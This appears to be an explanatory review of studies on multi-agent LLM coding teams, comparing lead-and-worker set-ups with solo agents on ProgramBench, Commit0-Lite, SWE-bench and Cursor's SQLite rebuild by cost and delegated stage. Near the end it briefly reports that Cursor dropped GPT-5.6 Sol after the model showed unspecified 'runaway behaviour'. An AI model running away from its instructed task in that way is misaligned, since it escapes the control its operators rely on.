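These results would make sense if teams mainly helped weaker agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues argue for a version of this idea in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They found that the solo agent's score was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help. They conclude that adding agents is unlikely to improve the result once a solo agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks.

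Researchers from Google and MIT tested nine models on six benchmarks, alone and in four kinds of team, 260 configurations in total. Unlike Cohere and Vals AI, they tried to hold the computing budget constant. According to their preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), teams and solo agents both used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial on average, so each member of a team had fewer tokens to use than an agent working alone.

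Whether a team helped depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can study company filings and news separately, a lead agent with workers raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a solo agent. Teams also did slightly worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, where solo agents averaged 0.522 and teams with a lead averaged 0.506.

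The 45% threshold comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. Leaving out smaller terms, it adds the following amount to the predicted score of a system with n agents:

(0.040 − 0.236 × P) × log(1 + n)

Here P is the solo agent's score, in standard deviations above or below the average. The predicted gain from adding agents falls to zero when P is 0.040 ÷ 0.236, or 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, adding agents lowers the predicted score.

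The exact threshold is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average solo score to 0.66 above it. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, also point out that the 0.236 is no longer statistically significant under Kim and colleagues' own stricter analysis.

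Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of teams in 15 of 16 validation cases (94%). Each case paired a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Both benchmarks were among the six used to fit the formula, and each pairing had only 20 tasks. With so few tasks, a lucky solo run can produce the predicted pattern by raising the baseline and shrinking the team's gain at the same time.

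The check also counted only the best of the four kinds of team in each pairing. On Terminal-Bench, solo agents averaged 0.344, well below the threshold, but teams with a lead and workers averaged 0.278. A user who followed the rule and built that kind of team, which is also the kind Cohere studied, would have got a worse result than with a solo agent.

Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer-service tasks, where an agent talks to a simulated user. In two of their cases, the rule predicted that teams would do better, but the teams lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a spending limit, the teams at best matched the solo agents while using 5.5 times as many tokens. However, the teams were poorly designed in one respect, because the lead planned without seeing the descriptions of its worker's tools. The result is evidence against applying the rule everywhere, but weaker evidence about well-built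 teams.

The GPT-5.6 models are a convenient test of the rule because their solo scores fall on both sides of 45%. If the rule applied to ProgramBench, Luna should gain from a team, Terra should gain almost nothing, and Sol should gain nothing or do worse.

| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo reward, minimal prompting | 0.347 | 0.452 | 0.521 |
| Solo reward, guided prompting | 0.374 | 0.471 | 0.577 |
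| Gain, minimal asynchronous team | 4.3 points | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| Gain, minimal blocking team | 4.4 points | 3.4 points | 9.7 points |
| Gain, asynchronous three-stage team | 2.8 points | 7.4 points | 5.5 points |
| Gain, blocking three-stage team | 3.0 points | 6.5 points | 5.4 points |

Sol gained in all four comparisons and gained more than Luna in three of them. The pattern is clearer relative to how much each model could still improve. With minimal prompting, the blocking team closed about 7% of the gap between the solo score and a perfect score for Luna, 6% for Terra and 20% for Sol, the most capable model in the family.

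This result doesn't refute Kim and colleagues, because Cohere's teams had several times the solo agent's budget. A strong model might do better with a team that adds computing but worse with one that only divides a fixed amount. The GPT-6 Sol result has the same limitation, because the team that beat the solo agent's 77.6% cost 2.5 times as much.

The two studies also measure success differently. Kim and colleagues' threshold refers mainly to the share of tasks that an agent completes, while a ProgramBench reward of 0.45 means the rebuilt programs pass 45% of their tests on average. If ProgramBench counted only perfect rebuilds, all three models would probably score far below 45% on their own, and the rule would predict that each would benefit from a team.

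## Delegating the planning, the coding or the checking

Workers in a three-stage team investigate, write code and test it, so the team's score doesn't show which of those jobs was worth paying for. In their second experiment, Samway and colleagues kept Sol in every role but had the lead use workers for only one stage and do the other two itself. Teams that delegated only the planning scored as high as three-stage teams at half the cost. Teams that delegated only the coding or only the checking gained less than half as much.

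| All-Sol set-up | Lead | Reward | Cost per task | Points per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided solo agent | | 0.577 | $0.38 | |
| Planning team | waits | 0.634 | $1.12 | 3.8 |
| Planning team | keeps working | 0.636 | $1.24 | 3.4 |
| Coding team | waits | 0.596 | $0.78 | 2.4 |
| Coding team | keeps working | 0.593 | $0.84 | 1.7 |
| Checking team | waits | 0.600 | $1.07 | 1.7 |
| Checking team | keeps working | 0.591 | $1.15 | 0.9 |
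| Three-stage team | waits | 0.631 | $2.29 | 1.4 |
| Three-stage team | keeps working | 0.632 | $2.55 | 1.3 |

The last column gives each team's efficiency relative to the guided solo agent. Samway and colleagues report 3.8 for planning, 1.4 for the three-stage team and at most 2.4 for any other stage. The remaining figures are calculated from the rewards and costs in the table.

Planning teams scored 3.4 to 4.5 points higher than coding or checking teams with the same kind of lead. Three runs of the same team never differed by more than 1.8 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear whether coding or checking teams did better, since checking teams scored 0.4 points higher when the lead waited and 0.2 points lower when it kept working. The difference between planning and three-stage teams is just as small.

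A user who can't afford a planning team on every task could run one on a random 54% of tasks and use the guided solo agent on the rest. This would cost an average of $0.78 a task, the same as using coding teams, the cheapest teams, for every task. The expected reward would be about 0.608, compared with 0.596 for coding teams.

Delegating all three stages gained less than the sum of the gains from delegating each one alone. With leads that wait, teams that delegated just planning, coding or checking gained 5.7, 1.9 and 2.3 points respectively, a total of 9.9, while the team that delegated all three gained 5.4. Once workers had done the investigating, delegating the other stages apparently added little.

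A Sol lead that decides for itself when to delegate also tends to delegate too much. With minimal prompting, the blocking team made about six assignments per task and scored 0.618 for $1.28. The planning team made between three and four, and scored higher for less money. Part of that difference probably comes from the written procedure, which only the planning team had.

### Why planning helps on ProgramBench

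An agent on ProgramBench first has to find out what to build, because the original program, as Yang and colleagues put it, "must be queried to be understood". They compare the agent to a developer who asks a product manager what a command should print. They audited all 200 tasks and found no hidden test that used an option missing from the documentation, so an agent can discover any behaviour the tests check by running the same command on the original program.

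Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a revised set of 50 such tasks, notes that four frontier agents in the original study spent 23% to 34% of their actions probing the program.

Samway and colleagues give roughly this explanation for the advantage of delegating the planning. Several workers can probe the program at once without interfering with each other, and the lead learns more about the program from their reports before it starts to write. The lead then writes all the code, so it doesn't have to fit together parts from different workers.

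Dividing the code is harder. Solo GPT-5.6 agents typically put the whole program in one source file, so a lead delegating the coding has to split the program into parts it would not otherwise need. Sol leads did most of the work themselves. Workers generated about a fifth of the tokens in coding teams, compared with 39% to 51% in planning teams.

Sharing the coding can also hurt performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes CooperBench, a study in which the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs. Sol's coding teams did slightly better than the solo agent, possibly because one lead decided how the parts would fit together and gave each worker separate files.

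It is less certain that the workers themselves make planning teams better. The guided solo agent made only 22 tool calls per task, including all its reading, writing and testing, while planning teams made 71 to 85. Sol may stop investigating too early when it works alone. A solo agent told to run the original program fifty more times before writing any code might learn just as much, but Samway and colleagues didn't try this.

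A team would probably still do the extra investigating more cheaply than a single agent. An agent rereads its whole conversation at every step, so total rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If every call adds the same amount of text, one agent that makes 72 calls rereads nearly four times as much as four agents that make 18 each. The measured costs are consistent with this. The blocking planning team made three times as many calls as the solo agent, but each call cost about the same, at 1.6 cents for the team and 1.7 for the solo agent.

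### When the leads called on their workers

Samway and colleagues also examined when the leads gave out their assignments, relative to changes in the source code. They used 600 runs of each kind of blocking team, three for every task. To find the changes, they searched the commands of the lead and its workers for those that wrote to a file, for example by applying a patch or opening a text editor. They excluded writes to temporary folders and to the compiled program.

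The study counted the time before the first edit as planning, the time between the first and last edits as coding, and the time after the last edit as checking.

| Blocking team | Assignments per 200 tasks | Before first edit | Between first and last edit | After last edit | Added cost per assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 674 | 100% | 0% | 0% | $0.22 |
| Coding | 429 | 74.7% | 25.1% | 0.2% | $0.19 |
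| Checking | 599 | 0% | 55.0% | 45.0% | $0.23 |
| Three-stage | 1,625 | 48.9% | 32.5% | 18.6% | $0.24 |

The added cost per assignment, calculated here from the rounded costs per task, is similar for all four teams. A team's cost therefore depends mostly on how many assignments its lead gives out. Planning leads gave out all 674 of theirs in a single burst, before anyone had written code. Three-stage leads gave out 794 before the first edit and about 830 afterwards, but earned no more reward.

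The three periods don't match the team names exactly. Three quarters of the coding assignments came before the first edit, probably because the workers who received them wrote the first code. More than half of the checking assignments came before the last edit, since the lead repaired faults after the checkers reported them. The search may also have missed some edits.

This makes it harder to say what the three-stage team's later assignments achieved. Samway and colleagues conclude that these assignments added no reward. But some of the 794 early assignments were probably for coding, in which case the three-stage team may have investigated less than the planning team and made up the difference later. This doesn't affect the choice between the two teams, because the three-stage team costs twice as much for the same score.

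Timing may also help explain why checking gained so little. The search found no edits after 45% of the checking assignments, so unless it missed some, nobody changed the code in response to them. Either those checkers found nothing wrong or the lead did not act on what they found, and the user paid for their work either way.

### Terra gained from the later stages

Planning was also the most efficient stage to delegate for all-Terra teams, but delegating only planning scored lower than delegating all three stages. With a lead that waits, the planning team scored 0.509 at $0.39 a task, and the three-stage team scored 0.536 at $0.94. With a lead that keeps working, the three-stage team scored 3.0 points higher. The extra delegation, which did not improve Sol's score, gained Terra about 2.5 points per $100.

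Delegated checking added 2.8 to 3.6 points for Terra and 1.4 to 2.3 for Sol, possibly because Terra is the weaker lead and leaves more mistakes for checkers to find. That explanation doesn't fit Luna, which is weaker still but gained less than a point from checking. Luna's planning teams also beat its three-stage teams. The results differ too much between models to treat the finding that planning alone is enough as a general rule.

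### A benchmark with the plan already made

If planning has an advantage on ProgramBench because the agent has so much to discover, that advantage should disappear on a task where everything is written down. Samway and colleagues tested this with Commit0-Lite, in which agents rebuild 16 Python libraries (collections of code that other programs can use).

Researchers at Cornell and Cohere built the benchmark, *Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), from 54 working libraries. They emptied the body of every public function and deleted the private functions, which only the library itself uses. The agent gets the remaining files, which still contain the public functions' names, along with the library's manual and the tests that determine its score. It can run those tests any number of times. The Lite version contains the 16 libraries with fewer functions to fill in.

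Among the teams that delegated a single stage, those that delegated coding did best in eight of ten settings, and those that delegated planning were never clearly the best. Samway and colleagues attribute this to what the agent receives at the start. The file layout and empty functions already amount to a plan, and checking the work by running the supplied tests takes little effort. Most of what remains is filling in functions, which several workers can do at once.

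The functions in these libraries call one another, which could make the coding hard to divide. Zhao and colleagues chose whole libraries partly because of these dependencies, and their own agent filled in the files in order, starting with those that the others depend on. A worker can still write code that calls an unfinished function if it knows the function's name, inputs and outputs. On Commit0, the files and the manual already provide most of this information, but on ProgramBench the lead would have to work it out first.

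A lead agent rebuilding jq, a tool for JSON files, could have workers investigate its error messages and output formats, then write the program from their reports. If the lead assigned the coding before this investigation, the workers writing the file reader and the output code would each have to work out parts of jq's behaviour for themselves, and they might reach different conclusions.

For TinyDB, a worker sent to investigate would mostly summarise a manual that the lead can read itself, and a checker would run the same 201 tests that everyone has. The lead would do better to give each worker a few files to fill in and have it run the relevant tests until they pass. Someone deciding where to use workers could first ask how much of the required behaviour is already written down.

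The Commit0-Lite results support this advice only weakly. If the three stages were equally good and the ten settings were independent, one stage would come first in eight or more settings only about 1% of the time. But the settings all use the same 16 libraries, so they are not independent. One or two libraries that happen to suit coding workers could determine which stage comes first in most settings. Samway and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, and they describe the differences as only an indication of direction.

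Sol already gets a perfect score on 12 of the 16 libraries, so a Sol team could do better on only four. Passing an extra 16% of the tests for one of those four would raise the average by one point.

In 2024, the best agent that Zhao and colleagues tested passed about 29% of the Lite tests. Samway and colleagues suspect that newer models do so well partly because they have trained on these public libraries. This may also help explain the result, since a model that has already learned how TinyDB works would gain little from planners, even without a manual.

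### Matching the team to the task

Better evidence that the right structure depends on the task comes from outside the Cohere study. On 1 December 2026, *The New Science of Managing Agents*, by Lattimer, Chong and colleagues at Northeastern and Stanford, proposed a field called Agent Management Science to study how to organise and oversee AI agents. The paper takes many of its ideas from research on human organisations, including contingency theory, which holds that no single structure is best for every kind of work.

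In the ProgramLab experiment, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. Which structure scored higher depended on the task, and the gain was at most 13 points. The experiment changed how the agents were grouped, not which stage they worked on, so it supports the general idea that the best structure depends on the task but does not confirm that planners suit unknown programs and coders suit finished specifications.

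Lattimer and colleagues also tested teams on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Independent GPT-6.1 Sol agents solved 35% of them, and a team of four solved 57%. A larger organisation that worked in phases solved 78%. Its agents explored alternative lines of reasoning, and a team then checked each promising answer. The phases were meant to stop the agents from settling on one idea too early.

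Checking may well help more in mathematics than on ProgramBench. A lead rebuilding jq can compare its program with the original at any time, but an open-ended proof has no finished version to compare with. The increase from 35% to 78% doesn't show how much checking helped, because it combines the effects of broader exploration and better checking. There were also only 23 problems, so each one accounts for more than four percentage points.

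Some tasks may not suit a team with a manager. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared teams of ten agents, all using the model Qwen3.8-27B, with and without a manager that assigned the work. On three tasks, the managed teams scored lower than both the teams without a manager and agents working independently, at every budget. On one of these tasks, Borden Source Inversion, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5.

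Workers in the managed teams never heard from each other, and neither did workers in most of the Cohere teams. In the teams without a manager, agents mostly told each other what they had tried and how it had scored. Good solutions spread quickly this way. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes.

Agents on ProgramBench never see their scores on the hidden tests, so they would gain less from this kind of copying. They can share scattered observations about a program, and a lead that collects those in one place may be more useful. But Samway and colleagues tested only teams with a lead, so a team of equals could still be better at investigating an unknown program.

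## A strong lead with cheap workers

Workers in a planning team only investigate and report, so they may not need to be as capable as the lead, which writes the program. In their third experiment, Samway and colleagues kept Sol as the lead and replaced its workers with Luna, whose tokens cost about a twentieth as much. The team with Luna planners scored higher than Sol alone and cost a few cents more per task, but the team with Luna coders scored lower than Sol alone.

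| Work given to Luna | Sol lead | Reward | Compared with guided solo Sol | Compared with Sol workers | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | waits | 0.601 | +2.4 points | −3.3 points | $0.40 |
| Planning | keeps working | 0.605 | +2.8 | −3.1 | $0.50 |
| Coding | waits | 0.564 | −1.3 | −3.2 | $0.43 |
| Coding | keeps working | 0.563 | −1.4 | −3.0 | $0.45 |
| Checking | waits | 0.587 | +1.0 | −1.3 | $0.44 |
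| Checking | keeps working | 0.581 | +0.4 | −1.0 | $0.48 |
| All three stages | waits | 0.569 | −0.8 | −6.2 | $0.52 |
| All three stages | keeps working | 0.581 | +0.4 | −5.1 | $0.72 |

The guided solo Sol agent scores 0.577 for $0.38 a task.

The paper's main figures for mixed teams come from the planning team whose lead keeps working. With Luna planners, this team scores 0.605 at $0.50 a task, compared with 0.636 at $1.24 with Sol planners. Those scores are 2.8 and 5.9 points above the solo agent's, so Luna planners deliver 47.5% of the gain that Sol planners do. They add $0.12 a task to the solo agent's cost, which is 13.9% of the $0.86 that Sol planners add.

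The cost share is more precise than the reward share. The mixed team would recover 39% of the gain if its reward were half a point lower and 56% if it were half a point higher, so "about half" is a fair summary.

Luna planners are still a good use of the money. A user with a budget of $0.50 per task could instead run the all-Sol planning team on a random 14% of tasks and the guided solo agent on the rest, but the expected reward would be about 0.585, two points lower than with Luna planners on every task.

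### What Luna loses at each stage

Samway and colleagues conclude that cheap models are worth using as planners but not as coders. Replacing Sol workers with Luna lowered the team's score by about 3 points in either job, so this conclusion doesn't imply that Luna is much further behind Sol at writing code than at investigating.

Teams with Sol planners score almost 6 points higher than the solo agent, so they can lose 3 points and still come out ahead. Teams with Sol coders score less than 2 points higher, so losing 3 puts them below the solo agent.

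Luna seems to do more damage relative to its share of the work when it codes than when it plans. Luna coders generated only 17% to 18% of their team's tokens, while Luna planners generated 35% to 45%. A lead can also deal with a bad report more easily than with bad code. If a worker investigating jq reports the wrong exit code for a damaged file, the lead can rerun that command. If the worker writes a faulty file reader, the fault stays in the program unless the lead happens to test an input that triggers it.

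The loss from Luna coders is only 1.3 to 1.4 points, and a different set of programs might have shown a small gain. It is safer to conclude that they are a waste of money under a Sol lead, since they add 5 to 7 cents a task without raising the reward. Samway and colleagues put the coders' efficiency at −12.0 points per $100 when the lead waits.

Checking lost the least from the switch to Luna workers, but Sol checkers had added only about 2 points. The three-stage teams lost the most. With Luna workers, they scored about the same as Sol alone and cost up to almost twice as much.

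With minimal prompting, Luna workers did surprisingly well. When the lead waited for them, the team scored 0.575 for $0.31, nearly matching the guided solo agent at a lower price. When the lead kept working, Luna workers did no worse than Sol workers (0.564 against 0.559) and cut the cost from $0.91 to $0.36. These leads often finished before their workers reported, which may be why worker quality made so little difference.

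An outside study supports having the strong model write the code itself. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol as the lead on 50 long programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. Sol wrote the code, while small models that can run on a user's own hardware found the relevant files and ran the tests. Sol would normally have delegated that work to copies of itself, so the study is close to Cohere's comparison of Sol and Luna workers.

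| Workers under GPT-6.1 Sol | Tasks solved, of 50 | Lead told to write the code itself | Cost of GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 | no | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | no | 55% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 22 | no | 51% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29 | yes | 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 30 | yes | 34% |

MiniCPM5-2B is small enough to run on a laptop and solved none of the 30 tasks it attempted alone. It did no visible harm as a helper when the lead was instructed to make the code changes itself. Without those instructions, the team solved seven fewer tasks than a team of GPT-6.1 Sol and its copies.

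Gu and Lin think this agrees with the Cohere study. The evidence is indirect, because the same instructions also called for short reports and for the lead to check facts before relying on them, and either could have helped. Fifty tasks are also too few to detect a drop as small as the 3 points a Sol lead lost with Luna planners.

The percentages leave out the cost of running the small models. Including it at market prices for Qwen3.8-27B raises the total from 33% to 38%. The median task also took 38 minutes instead of 25.

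### Where the factor of 13 comes from

Samway and colleagues report a 13-fold advantage in reward per dollar for Luna planners over Sol planners. That figure comes from teams whose lead waits, where the mixed team costs only about $0.02 more per task than the solo agent.

The difference is probably so small because the lead costs less when it has workers. As a rough estimate, if Luna planners use as many tokens as the Sol planners they replace, they cost about 4 cents a task, leaving 36 cents for the lead. Sol alone costs 38 cents, presumably because it has to do some investigating that the workers would otherwise do. The 2-cent saving offsets about half the cost of the workers.

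When the lead keeps investigating while its workers run, its planners also cost about 4 cents by the same estimate, but the lead itself costs about 46 cents. Most of the extra 12 cents therefore pays for Sol, even though Samway and colleagues changed the setup by adding Luna.

For teams with this kind of lead, the advantage of Luna planners is much smaller. They gain 11.7 points per $100, compared with 3.4 points for Sol planners, a ratio of about 3.4. This ratio comes from rounded figures and could be anywhere from about 3 to 4, but the paper's own percentages give the same result (47.5 / 13.9 = 3.4). Samway and colleagues take their most striking ratio from one kind of team and their shares of gain and cost from the other. A user choosing between Luna and Sol planners can expect the advantage to depend on whether the lead waits.

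Neither ratio measures the value of upgrading from Luna planners to Sol. The upgrade adds 3.1 to 3.3 points and costs $144 to $148 across the benchmark, or a little over 2 points per $100. It provides about half of the total gain from planning, but costs much more than the half that Luna planners provide.

### Changing the lead

Samway and colleagues kept Luna as the workers and varied the lead to see how much that choice matters. The table shows planning teams whose lead keeps working.

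| Lead | Guided solo reward | Reward with Luna planners | Gain | Cost per task with planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.374 | 0.425 | 5.1 points | $0.04 |
| Terra | 0.471 | 0.516 | 4.5 points | $0.20 |
| Sol | 0.577 | 0.605 | 2.8 points | $0.50 |

Cohere's study reports that reward rises by 20.9% when Terra replaces Luna as the lead, and by a further 15.4% when Sol replaces Terra. The rewards in its results table give increases of about 21% and 17%. In either case, each upgrade adds about 9 points.

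The team with a Terra lead still scores 6 points below the guided solo Sol agent, at about half the cost. A bare Sol agent does at least as well as the team, scoring 0.521 for $0.24 per task, which is four cents more than the team costs. Samway and colleagues conclude that users should invest in the lead, because cheap workers can't make up for a weak lead.

That advice is sound for this benchmark, but the figures don't show that a stronger lead makes better use of its workers. The same Luna planners added 5.1 points for a Luna lead and only 2.8 for a Sol lead. A team with a Sol lead scores higher because Sol is better at the task to begin with. Perhaps a strong lead gains less from each report because it would have found much of the same information on its own.

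Whether to avoid cheap coders also depends on the lead. Luna coders lowered the score of a Luna lead by 2 to 3 points and that of a Sol lead by just over 1. But a Terra lead with Luna coders scored 0.482, about a point higher than Terra alone. A Terra lead that kept working also did as well with Luna planners as with Terra planners, at less than half the cost ($0.20 instead of $0.42). Terra is closer to Luna in ability than Sol is, so handing work to Luna lowers the quality of its work less.

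Mixed teams make up much of the Pareto frontier. Among solo agents and teams whose lead chose the number of workers, eight on the frontier cost between 13 and 50 cents a task. Six are mixed teams and two are solo Sol agents.

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, found a similar pattern with different models. They paired planners and executors on five benchmarks covering software repairs, mathematics, finance, medical records and general tool use. Teams of two different models made up the frontier on each. The executors did most of the work, including the coding, and typically cost about six times as much as the planners, so a cheap executor saved more than a cheap planner would have.

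### A manager that can't open the files

In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) also gave all the coding to the cheaper model. The manager, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a bug report but has no access to the software. It sends the worker, GPT-5-mini, up to three questions to investigate at a time, and can send more after reading the reports. It then writes a plan, ideally with the exact text to replace. The worker edits the files, and the manager reviews the result and can ask for corrections, up to a total of three rounds of coding.

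Liu ran the system on 200 bug fixes from SWE-bench Lite.

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sonnet manager, GPT-5-mini worker | 62% |
| Sonnet alone | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini works, Sonnet only reviews | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 51% |

The team solved 124 tasks and Sonnet alone solved 120, a difference too small to show that the team is better. But the manager clearly helped the worker, which solved only 101 tasks alone. Most of the benefit came from directing the investigation and writing the plan, since reviewing finished work added just two points.

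Liu estimates that the team used 6,600 Sonnet tokens and about 60,000 tokens from the cheaper model per task, compared with 30,000 Sonnet tokens when Sonnet worked alone. These figures are based on typical prompt and session lengths, not actual bills.

Liu then used GPT-5-mini as both manager and worker on 50 of the tasks. The team solved 21, and GPT-5-mini alone solved 22. Liu concludes that a manager has to be more capable than its worker, and that otherwise the structure only adds overhead. A difference of one task in 50 is too small to show that the team performed worse, and Liu notes that repeating the same set-up on a small sample can change the result by ten percentage points.

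The comparison between managers is more convincing. With the same worker and procedure, the Sonnet manager solved 32 of those 50 tasks. Liu found that the weak manager often wrote plausible plans that named nonexistent files or missed the cause of the bug, and that the worker then followed them faithfully.

In Cohere's study, an all-Luna planning team scored about 5 points higher than Luna alone, which contradicts the general rule that equally weak agents gain nothing from working as a team. But the Luna lead could run the original program to check what its workers told it, and it wrote the code itself, neither of which Liu's manager could do. When a Luna lead passed the coding to Luna workers, the team scored lower than Luna alone, as one would expect from Liu's account.

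### Cursor's SQLite rebuild

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, reported a much larger success with cheap coders on 20 July 2026. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how large teams of agents rebuilt the SQLite database in the programming language Rust. The agents worked from SQLite's 835-page manual, without the source code, the tests, the original executable or internet access.

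The system has two kinds of agent, planners and workers. Planners write no code. They divide the project into parts and can divide those parts again among further planners. Workers carry out the smallest pieces and do no planning.

Lin measured progress with sqllogictest, a collection of millions of database queries with known answers. The agents didn't know they would be scored on it. Cursor tried four combinations of models, each in an old and a new version of the system. After four hours, the new version's databases answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, and all four later reached 100%. The old version's scores ranged from 11% to 77%.

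| Planner | Worker | Cost, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

The totals for the two middle rows come from a chart reproduced in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. The chart also shows Opus 4.8 alone at $5,153 and Fable 5 alone at $20,057. Lin graded those two runs only informally and drew no conclusion about their quality.

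Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. Composer is its own model, and SpaceX, which recently bought Cursor's parent company, also owns Grok.

Planners used at most 31% of the tokens in any run, and less than 10% in most, but they could account for a much larger share of the cost. With Opus planning and Composer coding, planners cost roughly $930, about two thirds of the total, and workers cost $411. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, planners cost about $1,190 and workers $9,373, so almost all of the saving from pairing Opus with Composer came from the workers.

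The Opus and Composer run cost about an eighth as much as the GPT-5.5 run. It also used less than a fifth of the tokens (2.6 billion compared with 14.7 billion, according to a chart in The Decoder). The Decoder's article nevertheless attributes the gap in worker costs almost entirely to Composer's low price.

For the workers alone, Lin's figures imply that token use was four to eight times lower and the price per token three to six times lower. The drop in tokens therefore mattered at least as much as the lower price. Cursor's data don't show how much of the drop in tokens came from Opus's planning, Composer's way of working or chance.

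The run with Fable planners cost $895 more than the run with Opus planners. Fable's price per token was about twice that of Opus, but the Fable planners used so many fewer tokens that they cost slightly less. The increase came from the Composer workers, which used several times as many tokens under Fable as under Opus.

### Why cheap coders succeeded at Cursor

The Decoder puts Composer at about the level of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on benchmarks. It costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, only two to two and a half times Luna's price. On ProgramBench, a bare Opus 4.7 agent scores 0.51, close to Sol's 0.521 and far above Luna's 0.347. If Composer is that capable, Cursor gave the coding to a model closer in ability to Sol than to Luna.

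Jiang and colleagues tested worker strength more directly by keeping GPT-5.4 as the planner and changing the model that carried out its plans on SWE-bench Lite. With MiniMax-M2.7, a much cheaper model, the team solved 76.2% of the tasks, eight percentage points more than with GPT-5.4 in both roles. With each of four smaller open models, it solved between 11.8% and 39.8%.

However, a model's strength doesn't fully explain these results. MiniMax solved only 20.2% when following its own plans. GLM-5.1 solved 68.0% with its own plans but 44.0% with GPT-5.4's. A user would have to test a particular pair of models before relying on it.

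The two projects also started with different information. SQLite's manual describes the database in detail, and sqllogictest only checks whether queries return the right results. ProgramBench's tests also cover details that an agent can learn only by running the original program. Cohere's small experiment with Commit0-Lite, where delegating the coding worked best, also suggests that the starting information matters.

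Cursor also had agents plan and review repeatedly. Planners recorded shared design decisions in documents that the code referred to, and a neutral agent settled conflicting edits. Some reviewers saw a worker's full history, while others saw only the code. Lin suspects that these reviews did much to keep the quality up.

The old version of the system used the same models, so comparing it with the new version shows how much coordination mattered. With Grok 4.5, the old version produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits before Cursor stopped it in its second hour, while the new version produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. With Opus and Composer, the old version reached 97% with 19,013 lines of code, and the new version reached 100% with 4,645.

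The leads of Cohere's coding teams gave out only about two assignments, so the teams had far less opportunity to correct mistakes than Cursor's system did. A Sol lead with Luna coders spent about $0.43 on a program. Cursor's cheapest run spent about 3,000 times as much on one, which is enough to find and replace a lot of bad code.

Automatic scoring may make cheap workers more useful as well. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent assigns experiments to workers and an independent program scores every version they produce. Even with this scoring, cheaper workers beat stronger ones at the same total cost on some tasks and lost on others.

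Cursor's evidence also comes from a single program, and Lin reports one run of each combination in each version of the system. SQLite is public and widely used, so the models may have learned a lot about it in training. Cursor had planned to include GPT-5.6 Sol, the lead in Cohere's experiment, but dropped it after it showed runaway behaviour that the other models didn't. Lin thought Sol was more sensitive to the exact wording of its instructions, which Lin had no time to adjust.

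## From two to sixteen workers, and where the 70% saving comes from

In the earlier experiments, the lead decided how many workers to use, and a Sol lead with planners usually chose three or four. For their fourth experiment, Samway and colleagues gave a Sol lead exactly 2, 4, 8 or 16 Luna workers. In each team, the workers did only the planning, only the coding or only the checking, and the lead kept working while they ran. Each team attempted each of the 200 ProgramBench tasks once.

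Only the planning teams kept improving as they grew. A team of two planners scored 3.2% higher than the guided solo Sol agent, and a team of sixteen scored 7.1% higher. The solo agent's reward was 0.577, so the two teams scored about 0.595 and 0.618. Going from two planners to sixteen added 2.2 points (95% interval: 1.0 to 3.5), slightly more than the gain of about 1.8 points from the solo agent to two planners.

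The coding and checking teams improved when they grew from two workers to four, then stopped improving. From four workers to sixteen, the coding team's score changed by −1.5 points (95% interval: −3.4 to 0.4) and the checking team's by −1.1 points (−2.6 to 0.3). Both intervals include zero, so sixteen workers may be no worse than four, but the largest improvement within either interval is only 0.4 points.

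### Why extra planners help and extra coders don't

To find the reason, Samway and colleagues checked the records of these runs for how often workers ran the original program, how long the assignments and reports were, and who edited the source code.

| | 2 workers | 16 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Planners' runs of the original program, whole team | 15 | 109 |
| Length of the planners' reports, whole team | 17,000 characters | 75,000 characters |
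| Length of each coder's assignment | 1,400 characters | 400 characters |
| Luna coders' share of source edits | 54% | 85% |
| Each checker's runs of the original program | 8.1 | 4.7 |

Each planner runs the original program about seven times, whatever the team's size, so sixteen planners make about seven times as many observations as two. Their reports also overlap less as the team grows, so the added planners give the lead new findings. With jq, two planners might split the work into output formats and error messages, while one of sixteen could spend all its runs on how jq prints very large numbers. The Sol lead still writes nearly all the code, so adding planners doesn't mean that Luna writes more of the program.

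The lead investigates for the same number of steps before handing out the coding, however large the team is, so sixteen coders divide the same plan that two would. Each coder gets a shorter description of its part and runs the original program only about once. After the last coder reports, the lead runs the original five or six times, whether it has two modules to combine or sixteen. With a larger team, the weaker model therefore writes more of the program and the lead checks each part less.

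Coders overlapped on only 0.1% of the files they wrote, so conflicting edits were not the problem. The rule that each worker gets its own files seems to have held even with sixteen coders.

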